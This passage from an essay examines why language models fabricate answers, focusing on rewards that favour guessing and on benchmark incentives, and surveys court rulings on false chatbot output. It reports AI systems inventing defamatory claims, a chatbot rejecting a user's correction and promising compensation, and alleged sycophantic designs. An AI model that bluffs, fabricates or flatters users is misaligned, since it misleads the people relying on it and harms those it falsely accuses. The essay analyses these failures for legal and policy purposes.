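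Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover learning machines. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), accept that responsibility gaps exist but distinguish several kinds, because who deserves blame, who has to explain what happened, and who has to prevent it next time are separate questions. Their distinction helps with the confident errors that Guo and Li predict. If no affordable training would have prevented a particular false date, perhaps nobody deserves blame for it, but the developer can still owe an explanation, and a warning to users that such errors will happen.

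A common objection to Matthias is that someone is responsible for the decision to release an unpredictable machine. This is persuasive if the developer knew that the machine was unpredictable in a harmful way and could have waited or limited its use. The objection applies the same tests of foresight and alternatives to the model's release as to its reward.

### Would users accept "I don't know"?

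A developer might accept all this but reply that rewarding a model for abstaining would ruin the product. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made that case in The Conversation in September 2025. He argued that people used to getting an answer to nearly everything would quickly abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". He also said that estimating uncertainty requires more computing, which would be expensive for a service that handles millions of questions a day. He made an exception for critical work such as medical diagnosis, where errors cost more than the extra computing. If he is right about consumer products, rewarding abstention is not a reasonable alternative for a company that wants to keep its customers.

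The studies of raters give him some support, since refusals lowered a text's rating more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study. But scoring one reply is different from deciding to stop using a product, and a user who discovers that a chatbot invented a birthday might also leave. To settle the matter, a company would have to give two groups of customers models that differed only in how often they abstained, then count how many in each group were still using the product after a few months. Companies are well placed to run such trials, but none has published one.

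Released products suggest that the danger is smaller than Xing feared. Among ordinary commercial models, GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third. Test questions are much more obscure than what people usually ask, so a model that declines many of them may decline few everyday requests. If one request in twenty were as obscure as a SimpleQA question and a model declined half of those, it would decline 2.5% of all requests. A model that abstains selectively can therefore be much more cautious without seeming useless.

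Other releases fit Xing's prediction better. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two days after *Nature* published the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The blog reports that the model set an accuracy record of 57% on Artificial Analysis's test. It gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, or somewhat more than a third of all the questions. So OpenAI, which employed most of the paper's authors, released a model that nearly always guessed when it didn't know the answer, although the model's development would have begun well before the paper appeared in *Nature*.

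The blog treats the result as structurally inevitable, which goes further than Kalai and colleagues do and doesn't fit later models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 44 on the same version of the test. Right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 28% of its answers were wrong. At the cautious extreme, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives very few wrong answers. Developers are evidently selling both cautious and bold models, so the market doesn't force them all to sell bold ones.

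Kalai and colleagues' consistency check can be expensive to run because it needs three calls to the model instead of one. Their experiment cost $2,778.56 for four models, five versions of the prompt and 4,326 questions, or about 3 cents to generate, compare and mark each pair of answers. If roughly 2 cents of that is extra, checking ten million questions a day would add about $200,000 a day. A large company would pay less than these retail prices, but tripling the number of calls would still be a real expense.

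This objection applies only to methods that do extra work for every question. A model trained with a ternary reward either answers or abstains in a single reply, and GPT-5-mini abstained often without an extra check. A company could also reserve the expensive check for questions about medicine or law, where a false answer costs more than 3 cents.

### Have the benchmarks changed?

Some of the pressure to guess comes from outside any one company. If customers and investors compare models by accuracy, the first developer to train for abstention drops in the rankings, so nobody gains by moving first, even though everyone might prefer tests that penalize errors. This is why Kalai and colleagues wrote that adding "a few new uncertainty-aware tests on the side" is not enough and asked for changes to the main tests.

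A year later, most of the visible change is the addition of separate tests. Artificial Analysis launched its penalized test two months after the preprint, and in January 2026 added it to its Intelligence Index, the composite score it uses to rank models. The index is now in its fifth version and combines nine evaluations. Even if the penalized test is still one of them, it does little to discourage guessing. Suppose all nine count equally and guessing adds 2 points to each of the other eight. Guessing would then have to lower a model's score on the penalized test by more than 16 points to lower its overall score.

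Harvey's legal test is the best example of an existing benchmark that changed its scoring. Its rule against material hallucinations was introduced in version 1.1, when Artificial Analysis and Harvey added a check of every document against its sources.

Benchmark maintainers have revised many other tests. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined edition of 1,000 questions, the physics test CritPt has a second version, and the programming test Terminal-Bench has reached version 4.0. Artificial Analysis describes changes to the questions, the software and the time limits, but no penalty for wrong answers in any of the three. It also still lists GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both in the 2025 survey, without a penalty. Since maintainers were already rewriting their tests, adding a penalty would have taken little extra effort, so either they weren't persuaded to add one or they had other priorities.

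The slow uptake supports the claim that no single developer can fix the scoreboards, but it doesn't show that a developer can't fix its own model. A company controls the rewards it trains with and the test it uses to choose a release. It can also publish a score with errors subtracted before anyone requires it to, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Does blaming the benchmarks excuse the laboratories?

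In The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a favorable review of Kalai and colleagues' preprint, the writer blames competition between companies for the delay in dealing with hallucination. He also asks how anyone could persuade companies to adopt scoring that makes their products look worse. Comments below the review are harsher. One calls the paper "a giant cope" that blames the evaluations for a fault in the technology. Another complaint is that Kalai and colleagues should have said that OpenAI's own training did not adequately prepare the product for release.

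The argument's wording gives the criticism some basis. In the companion article, scoreboards "dominate" and motivate developers, who only respond. Yet the laboratories also write influential tests. OpenAI created SimpleQA, HealthBench (a set of medical conversations) and GDPval (a set of workplace tasks that Artificial Analysis uses). When a company says the field must change its evaluations, it is partly describing work it could do itself.

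An accuracy leaderboard also doesn't force a company to sell a model that bluffs. GPT-5-mini beat o4-mini on accuracy once the prompt asked for its best guess. A developer that runs its own benchmarks for a launch could add that instruction, report the higher accuracy, and still sell a model that abstains in ordinary use. This wouldn't work on an outside leaderboard that sends only the question, and customers might object if the company didn't disclose it. But it makes the excuse that competition left no choice much weaker.

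Reading the paper as a denial of responsibility takes the suspicion too far. Kalai and colleagues name training objectives as a cause alongside evaluations, and they use OpenAI's o4-mini as their example of a model that guesses too much. They also state, under the company's name, that the usual incentives produce false answers, which developers have ways to reduce. The paper is therefore useful evidence for anyone who later wants to show that OpenAI understood the problem.

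## What courts have decided about false AI answers

Courts in several countries have ruled on false answers from chatbots and AI search tools. They have mostly asked whose statement the answer was, whether anyone believed it, and whether it did any harm. They have hardly considered why the model produced a false answer.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American case began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and correctly replied that it couldn't read documents.

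Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT described a lawsuit that didn't exist. In it, the foundation's founder was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling money as its treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post. Walters (2025) added in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that ChatGPT had also supplied the full text of the made-up complaint.

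Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, or harming someone's reputation by making a false statement about them to another person. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the undisputed facts are enough to decide the case. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), sets out her three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim.

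A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reasonable reader could take it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned of errors. Riehl had also seen the program invent things before. He had the real complaint, and within about an hour and a half he knew that ChatGPT's account was false.

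Walters had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent, but he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. His main argument was that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented facts. The judge replied that such a rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). That would be strict liability, and Georgia defamation law requires fault.

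Cason also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to meet the harder test of "actual malice" by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. OpenAI argued that none of its employees had known about the output before Riehl saw it. This will be true of nearly every fabrication, because the software writes each answer on demand. Walters replied that OpenAI's warnings proved its awareness, and he compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true. The judge instead treated the warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence against malice.

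**Damages.** Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for any loss. American law sometimes presumes harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The judge's reply about releasing ChatGPT leaves a narrower argument open. A claimant could accept that developers may release imperfect models but argue that a careful developer would have trained this one differently, for example by rewarding abstention. This would not make OpenAI liable for every error, because the court would compare what the company did with what it could reasonably have done, as is usual in negligence cases.

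Walters had no expert to make that case. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, gave the evidence about training. He cited reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of the ways the company had reduced hallucination, and Walters did not rebut him. By then, Leng and colleagues had found that reward models favour answers that state high confidence, and Wen and colleagues had found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. An expert for Walters could have cited both studies to show that the method carries a risk, but they would not have shown that OpenAI had used it carelessly. Walters would still have lost on the other two grounds.

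After the ruling, Walters' lawyer told the ABA Journal that he was considering his options, but there are no reports of an appeal. A Georgia trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling offers limited guidance for stronger ones.

### Google's own words in Munich

A year later, a German court ruled against Google under rules that apply regardless of how careful the company had been. The case, 26 O 869/26, concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and linked the shop's owner and a subsidiary to subscription traps and frequent name changes. Six days later, a second overview added an allegation of invoices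 for telephone calls that never took place.

Munich Regional Court I found that the overviews connected the publishers with companies they had nothing to do with (LG München I, 2026). None of the linked pages made that connection, and the source listed first, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers. On May 28, 2026, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. This was an interim injunction, a fast order that protects a claimant before any full trial. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings.

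The main dispute was over whose statement an overview is. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to whatever the linked pages contain. Its operator has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible instead, for these reasons:

- The overviews answered the question in their own words and organized the material under their own headings, with advice on what to do about the supposed scam.
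- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google chose to offer the system, and only Google can influence its algorithms.
- The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims, so treating Google as a mere search engine would leave them without adequate protection.

Two of these reasons apply only because the overview made something up. If it had accurately summarized a web page that accused the publishers of fraud, the claim would have had a source, and the publishers could have sued the page's owner. The ruling is therefore stronger for fabrications than for errors that a model repeats from the web.

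Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

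Checking the linked sources might not have helped much anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of Google's AI Overviews were correct with the Gemini 3 model, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. So a user who finds no support for a claim in those sources can't conclude that it is false.

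The court thought Google could do the checking itself, at least by comparing each overview with the pages it was based on. In the Walters case, OpenAI's expert had said it was technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of a model's answers as it produces them. The two positions can be reconciled, because an overview has source pages to check it against, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had no documents when it invented the lawsuit.

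Google's care didn't affect the result, because an injunction of this kind requires an unlawful interference and a risk that it will happen again, but no fault. Because most of the claims were damaging, Google had to prove them true, and the complaints it offered from customer review sites didn't do so. The publishers lost on two claims. One was that they worked with a debt collector. The court didn't consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The other, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, appeared in neither overview.

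In June 2026, Google told The Decoder that the decision to grant the injunction was "not yet final", and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) later reported that the company planned to appeal. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) listed the injunction as in force in July, and no ruling on appeal has been reported.

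### Other German rulings

Hamburg's regional court had reached a similar result in September 2025 (case 324 O 461/25). The campaign group Campact objected to a false statement, posted on X by xAI's chatbot Grok, that taxpayers funded the group. The court granted an interim injunction against xAI. It treated the post as the company's own statement because xAI had published it through Grok's account.

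The facts made this an easier case than Munich's. Grok's post appeared under the name of xAI's product, with no search results around it that might have made it look like someone else's content. Anyone on X could see the post, whereas ChatGPT had given its story about Walters only to Riehl. Like the Munich order, the injunction required no proof of financial loss and no finding about how carefully xAI had built the model.

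A Berlin court disagreed with the Munich approach within days. According to The Decoder, the Berlin court held in early June 2026 that AI Overviews are just another form of search result, so Google has only the limited liability of an indirect contributor. The context was different, but the court's legal classification conflicts with Munich's, and The Decoder expects Google to rely on the Berlin ruling in an appeal.

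Two other courts dealt with AI answers under competition law. In September 2025, the regional court in Frankfurt accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but according to PPC Land (2026), the claimant lost because the overview was not false. A higher court in Hamm found a comparable duty in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The Berlin decision makes it premature to conclude, as Vetrugno does, that the German rulings are converging. A Federal Court of Justice ruling in the Hamm case may settle part of the disagreement.

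### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese student asked a chatbot about a university campus and received false information. Cai recounts in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that when the student corrected the chatbot, it insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued the provider in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes.

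The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot couldn't make a promise of its own and its unprompted offer didn't bind the company. The judges also classified the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault. They found no fault because the provider had warned users about the system's limits and had taken measures against hallucination. The student had also shown no actual harm. Chinese press reports said that neither side appealed.

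The chatbot in this case rejected a correction and offered money to back its false answer. Its confidence made no difference to the outcome because the student hadn't lost anything by relying on the answer. A student who had missed an enrolment deadline or paid for a wasted journey would have had a better claim, but would still have needed to show that the provider's precautions were inadequate.

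Cai argues that courts are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. This is true in a limited sense, because courts in Hangzhou and Georgia looked at what the provider had done to reduce errors. But both providers won, and neither court set a minimum level of accuracy or specified how often a model should abstain.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to pay for a chatbot's false answer even if it didn't build the model. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his tickets. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

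Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it.

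The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Google made much the same argument in Munich and lost, although German law didn't require the publishers to show that anyone had relied on the overview.

Courts in Canada and China both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. As a result, Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot's mistake in British Columbia, but the provider in Hangzhou didn't have to keep its chatbot's promise. The decisions are consistent because Moffatt recovered a loss caused by the airline's carelessly giving him wrong information about its own fares, while the student in Hangzhou wanted the company to honor an offer it had never authorized.

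Air Canada said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts and names no AI developer. It suggests that a firm that deploys a chatbot can be liable to its customers even if no one establishes who trained the model or how.

### Lawsuits without a judgment

Several American claims avoid some of the weaknesses in the Walters case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The attorney general had sued other firms in the industry. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts because of the overview. If it can prove this, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that the company lost money as a result, neither of which was true in Walters.

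The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, claiming that its models had falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes. He says the statements continued after he told Google about them. This could matter for actual malice, because a company that has received a complaint can no longer claim it was unaware of the problem. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had used developer tools to induce hallucinations and had not identified anyone who was misled. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements, but they settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on that claim.

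In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman who had settled a disability claim to reopen it and helped her file a stream of baseless court papers, including one that cited a nonexistent case. Nippon Life is suing over its legal costs and accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license. Its claim therefore depends less on whether a statement was defamatory than on whether OpenAI should be held responsible for how someone else used ChatGPT's advice.

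None of these three lawsuits is known to have produced a judgment on liability. The allegations in them are untested.

### What the outcomes turned on

| Case | Result | Main reasons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Developer won | Reader didn't believe the answer; no proof of fault or harm | Trial court ruling, no reported appeal |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | Injunction | Google's own false statement | Interim order, appeal planned |
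| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Injunction | xAI's own false statement | Interim order |
| Hangzhou student | Provider won | No fault, no proven harm | Reportedly not appealed |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Deploying firm paid | Careless information, customer relied on it | Airline said it would comply |
| Wolf River, Starbuck and Nippon Life | None yet | Not decided | No known judgment on liability |

The remedy each claimant sought explains much of the pattern. The German claimants wanted false statements stopped, and courts can order that without finding that anyone was careless. Walters and the student sought money from a company, and both failed to prove fault or harm. Moffatt also sought money, but he had a receipt for his fare and a record of the answer he had relied on.

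In Germany, the first question was whose statement the AI answer was, because a search engine that merely passes on other people's content has a lighter duty. Walters lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia for other reasons. OpenAI had tried to end the case early by arguing, among other things, that ChatGPT's output wasn't a publication. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court rejected the motion without explanation. The later ruling compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher but didn't settle who publishes an AI answer. Inforrm (2026), a blog on media law, calls this one of the hardest open questions in English law too.

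The Munich court held Google responsible for the overview's statement as if Google were the speaker. But it gave the overview's negative judgment of the publishers little protection as free speech, partly because an algorithm had produced it and it didn't express anyone's conviction. Google therefore had less protection than a human critic would have had.

Whether the company had been told about the error also affected the results. The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address, and the lawyer resubmitted it through an online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview. The court considered whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide, since Google had received one and had not compared the overview with its sources. Walters, by contrast, never told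 OpenAI about the error before he sued.

Fabrications often change from one attempt to the next, which affected the two cases differently. OpenAI pointed out that Riehl and Walters had tried to recreate the false story and that there was no evidence ChatGPT had ever repeated it. Google argued that the overview had changed and the danger had passed. The Munich court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and nobody could rule out that the same algorithms would produce the claims again. It is much harder to show that a model will never generate a particular sentence than to show that a web page has been deleted.

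### The legal effect of disclaimers

In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings helped to show that a reasonable reader would not have taken the story as fact, and they also counted as evidence of care. In Hangzhou, warnings helped to show that the provider wasn't at fault. These rulings don't establish that a warning is enough without other precautions or a reader who already has doubts.

Riehl was an unusual reader because he had the real complaint, knew the foundation and had known Walters for years. Inforrm suggests that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people trust AI answers more. A warning also doesn't protect people who never see it. If Riehl had printed the embezzlement story, his readers would have seen a news report without the notice that appears under ChatGPT's text box. AEI (2025) uses a similar example to argue that, under the Walters ruling, a person defamed this way would have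 a better chance suing the newspaper than the AI developer.

A standing warning may be useful in court even though it doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. The notice Riehl saw, that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", appeared regardless of the answer. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about people, 50 of them false, and shows the same notice with each, a user who takes the notice seriously has to check all 1,000. If the model instead marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 40 of the false ones, the user can find 40 of the 50 errors by checking only those 100.

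If a standing disclaimer defeats most claims, developers have little legal reason to train models that abstain or express doubt about particular answers. Goldman writes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. AEI is more optimistic, arguing that the Walters ruling encourages companies both to warn users and to invest in training that reduces errors. The judge credited OpenAI with both, but she didn't have to decide whether the warnings would have been enough without the training.

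The Munich court's reasoning makes it more valuable for an AI answer to express doubt. The court noted that the overview gave no hint that it was unreliable, so an overview stating plainly that no evidence of a scam had been found, or that it might have the wrong company, would have been a different statement. But a vague warning might not have protected Google from liability. In Germany, a person who repeats a damaging rumor can be liable even if they add that it may be false, and the court was unimpressed by the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

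### Whether any court has examined the reward

None of the decisions described here examined whether a reward, a set of preference data or a fine-tuning method had made the model more likely to fabricate, and no other ruling on a false AI answer is known to have done so. Courts in copyright cases have looked more closely at training, but they ask what a model copied from its training text, not why it fabricates.

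In Georgia, training came up only as general evidence that OpenAI had been careful. The judge accepted unchallenged expert testimony that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce errors. She didn't have to consider how OpenAI's reward model scored "I don't know", and the description of methods in OpenAI's brief omits that detail. Goldman also points out that courts measure a leading company against an industry standard that the company largely sets itself. If every large developer gives abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, a claimant who relies on industry practice would have no basis for criticizing one developer for doing so.

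The Munich court came closest to considering the developer's control over the model, since it relied on Google's influence over the algorithms. But it used that influence only to decide that the overview was Google's own statement. After that finding, neither proof that Google had trained the model carefully nor proof that the reward favored guessing would have affected the publishers' case against Google.

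The tribunal ruled against Air Canada without any information from the airline about the nature of its chatbot. In the Hangzhou case, the provider's measures against hallucination mattered because liability depended on fault, but the student would have had to show that the provider should have done more.

The reward is therefore most likely to matter in a negligence case whose claimant believed the answer, suffered a real loss and can show what a more careful developer would have done. Such a claimant would probably need the company's internal comparisons of different rewards, which an American court can order it to hand over before trial. Walters completed that stage, but he argued about what OpenAI knew and how it warned users, and never presented the court with a different way of training the model.

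## Whether the choice of reward could count as a legal defect

No court is known to have decided whether a developer should have trained a chatbot with a different reward, so a hypothetical case is the easiest way to see how courts might apply existing law to that question.

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot for the maximum daily dose of an uncommon heart drug. The right answer is 4 mg. The model has learned nothing that supports any figure, but it answers "40 mg" without expressing doubt. She takes 40 mg and spends two weeks in hospital. The developer had trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Her lawyers argue that the developer should have given credit for "I don't know".

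Her physical injury helps her claim, because American product liability law generally doesn't compensate people who have only lost money. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a recent gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York law requires physical injury.

### Negligence and design defect

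A negligence claim is about the developer's conduct. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions about doses each year, and ten of its fabrications cause injuries costing $50,000 each, for a yearly loss of $500,000. If a different reward would prevent half of those injuries, a careful developer should adopt it whenever its full cost, including the value of the useful answers lost, is below $250,000 a year. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but her lawyers would look in the company's files for evidence of how many injuries a different reward would have prevented and what it would have cost.

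A design-defect claim is about the product, and many states judge it by a risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The best-known version is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute. Under that version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The woman would propose the reward for abstention as her alternative. The test is close to negligence because it depends on what a designer could reasonably have done, although lawyers often call this kind of liability strict.

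California law is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that a product's design caused her injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer would then have to produce evidence to justify its choice of reward.

### The stronger parts of the claim

The developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have built the alternative. Researchers have trained models with such rewards, and OpenAI reported rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. If the developer released a more cautious model after the injury, the plaintiff couldn't use that release to prove a defect under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but she could use it to show that the alternative was feasible if the developer disputed this.

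She also has good evidence that the risk was known, at least if the developer trained the model after OpenAI's September 2025 article on guessing. A claim about a model from early 2023 would be much weaker.

The drawbacks of the alternative are harder to judge. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for "I don't know" from −1 to 0 in the version of Llama that could consult documents, the model gave 20.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 3.7 fewer correct ones. On those figures, the change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is easily true of a wrong answer that leads to a tenfold overdose.

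But the developer sells one model for every purpose, and its expert would say that an experiment with a small model and short factual questions can't predict how a commercial chatbot would behave. The expert could add that some models trained this way stopped answering almost all questions. The woman could respond by proposing a narrower change that would keep the product more useful, such as rewarding abstention only on medical questions, or having the software withhold any dose it can't find in a reference work. But a narrower change may have little to do with the reward, in which case her claim becomes an ordinary complaint about a missing safeguard.

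### Proving that the reward caused one answer

Causation is probably the weakest part of her case. She usually has to show that the different reward would more likely than not have prevented her injury, and evidence that a reward raises the general rate of fabrication may not be enough.

In the Llama experiment, the totals imply that at least 51% of the original errors disappeared. For the larger Llama3.3-70B, the minimum is only 27%. The real shares could be higher, because the retrained model may have made new errors in place of old ones. But if 27% were the best figure available for a commercial model, she couldn't show from the totals alone that her error would probably have disappeared.

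Evidence about her own question would be better. Suppose the developer kept two copies of the model that differed only in the reward, and both sides could ask each copy for the dose 1,000 times. If the first copy gave a false dose 900 times and the second 50 times, the reward would account for nearly all the risk. But only the developer is likely to have such copies, and a court is more likely to order a company to hand over comparisons it has already made than to train a new model for the claimant.

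An easier test uses the model as released. Her expert could add a warning to the prompt that errors lose points. If the model then abstained, ignorance alone wouldn't explain the answer she got, but the reward would be only one of several possible causes.

She also has to show that the answer caused her injury. The developer might argue that after an "I don't know" she would have tried another chatbot and got the same incorrect number. It would certainly point to the notice that users should check medical information with a doctor. Under the Restatement's approach, a warning generally doesn't excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer. But a jury could still find her partly at fault for ignoring the notice. In many states, if she suffered $100,000 of damage and was 40% at fault, she would receive $60,000.

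### Whether a wrong dose is a defect in a product

In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court distinguished earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass.

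A developer would compare its chatbot to the encyclopedia, and the woman would compare it to the chart. She could reasonably answer the point about checking facts by saying that the publisher in *Winter* had printed an author's work, while the developer's own software produced the figure of 40 mg.

The first major American ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design was defective. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued, in part, that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside strict product liability. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. But she dismissed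 a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she reasoned that the app counts as a product as long as the alleged defect is in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. The Mondaq article, however, describes the product question as still open. This difference matters less than it seems, because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

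The distinction in *Garcia* could help or hurt the woman's case. The answer "40 mg" looks like an expression within the app. Her complaint, however, is that the developer built a product that gives a number whether or not it has a basis for one, which sounds like design. Her lawyers would want to describe the defect as a tendency and the answer she received as one example. But the tendency hurt her only through what that answer said.

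A design claim is easier to make when it doesn't depend on content, as a recent social media case shows. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman's mental health. Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications* that the case relied on features such as infinite scroll and beauty filters, not on the posts she saw. In June the judge upheld the verdict and, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of the content. Both companies have said they will appeal. A woman who took the wrong dose because of a model's answer couldn't make the same argument, because her injury depended on what the answer said.

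### Design claims now before the courts

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thoughts and had a "sycophantic design". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) stresses that none of the cases is about hallucinated facts. It also reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail, because that law doesn't traditionally cover services, but a negligence claim would survive.

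These cases are still relevant to fabrication because rewards can also encourage sycophancy. A complaint filed in April 2026 comes close to describing a training objective when it alleges that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no", as quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). The allegations are untested so far. If claimants in such a case obtained the company's reward data and a judge accepted the reward as part of the design, later claimants could make the same argument about abstention.

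Eight state attorneys general took another legal route on October 14, 2026, suing OpenAI in separate but closely coordinated complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The attorneys general also accuse it of falsely presenting its product as "trustworthy and reliable", citing harms such as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

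A state that sues over deceptive claims has to show that the company's public statements were misleading, but it usually doesn't have to trace a particular injury to a particular answer. If the company advertised reliability while its staff knew a reward encouraged guessing, records of that knowledge could be good evidence. Such a suit may be the easiest way for a reward to matter in an American court, although it leads to penalties and court orders more often than to compensation for a particular user.

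### Section 230 and generated text

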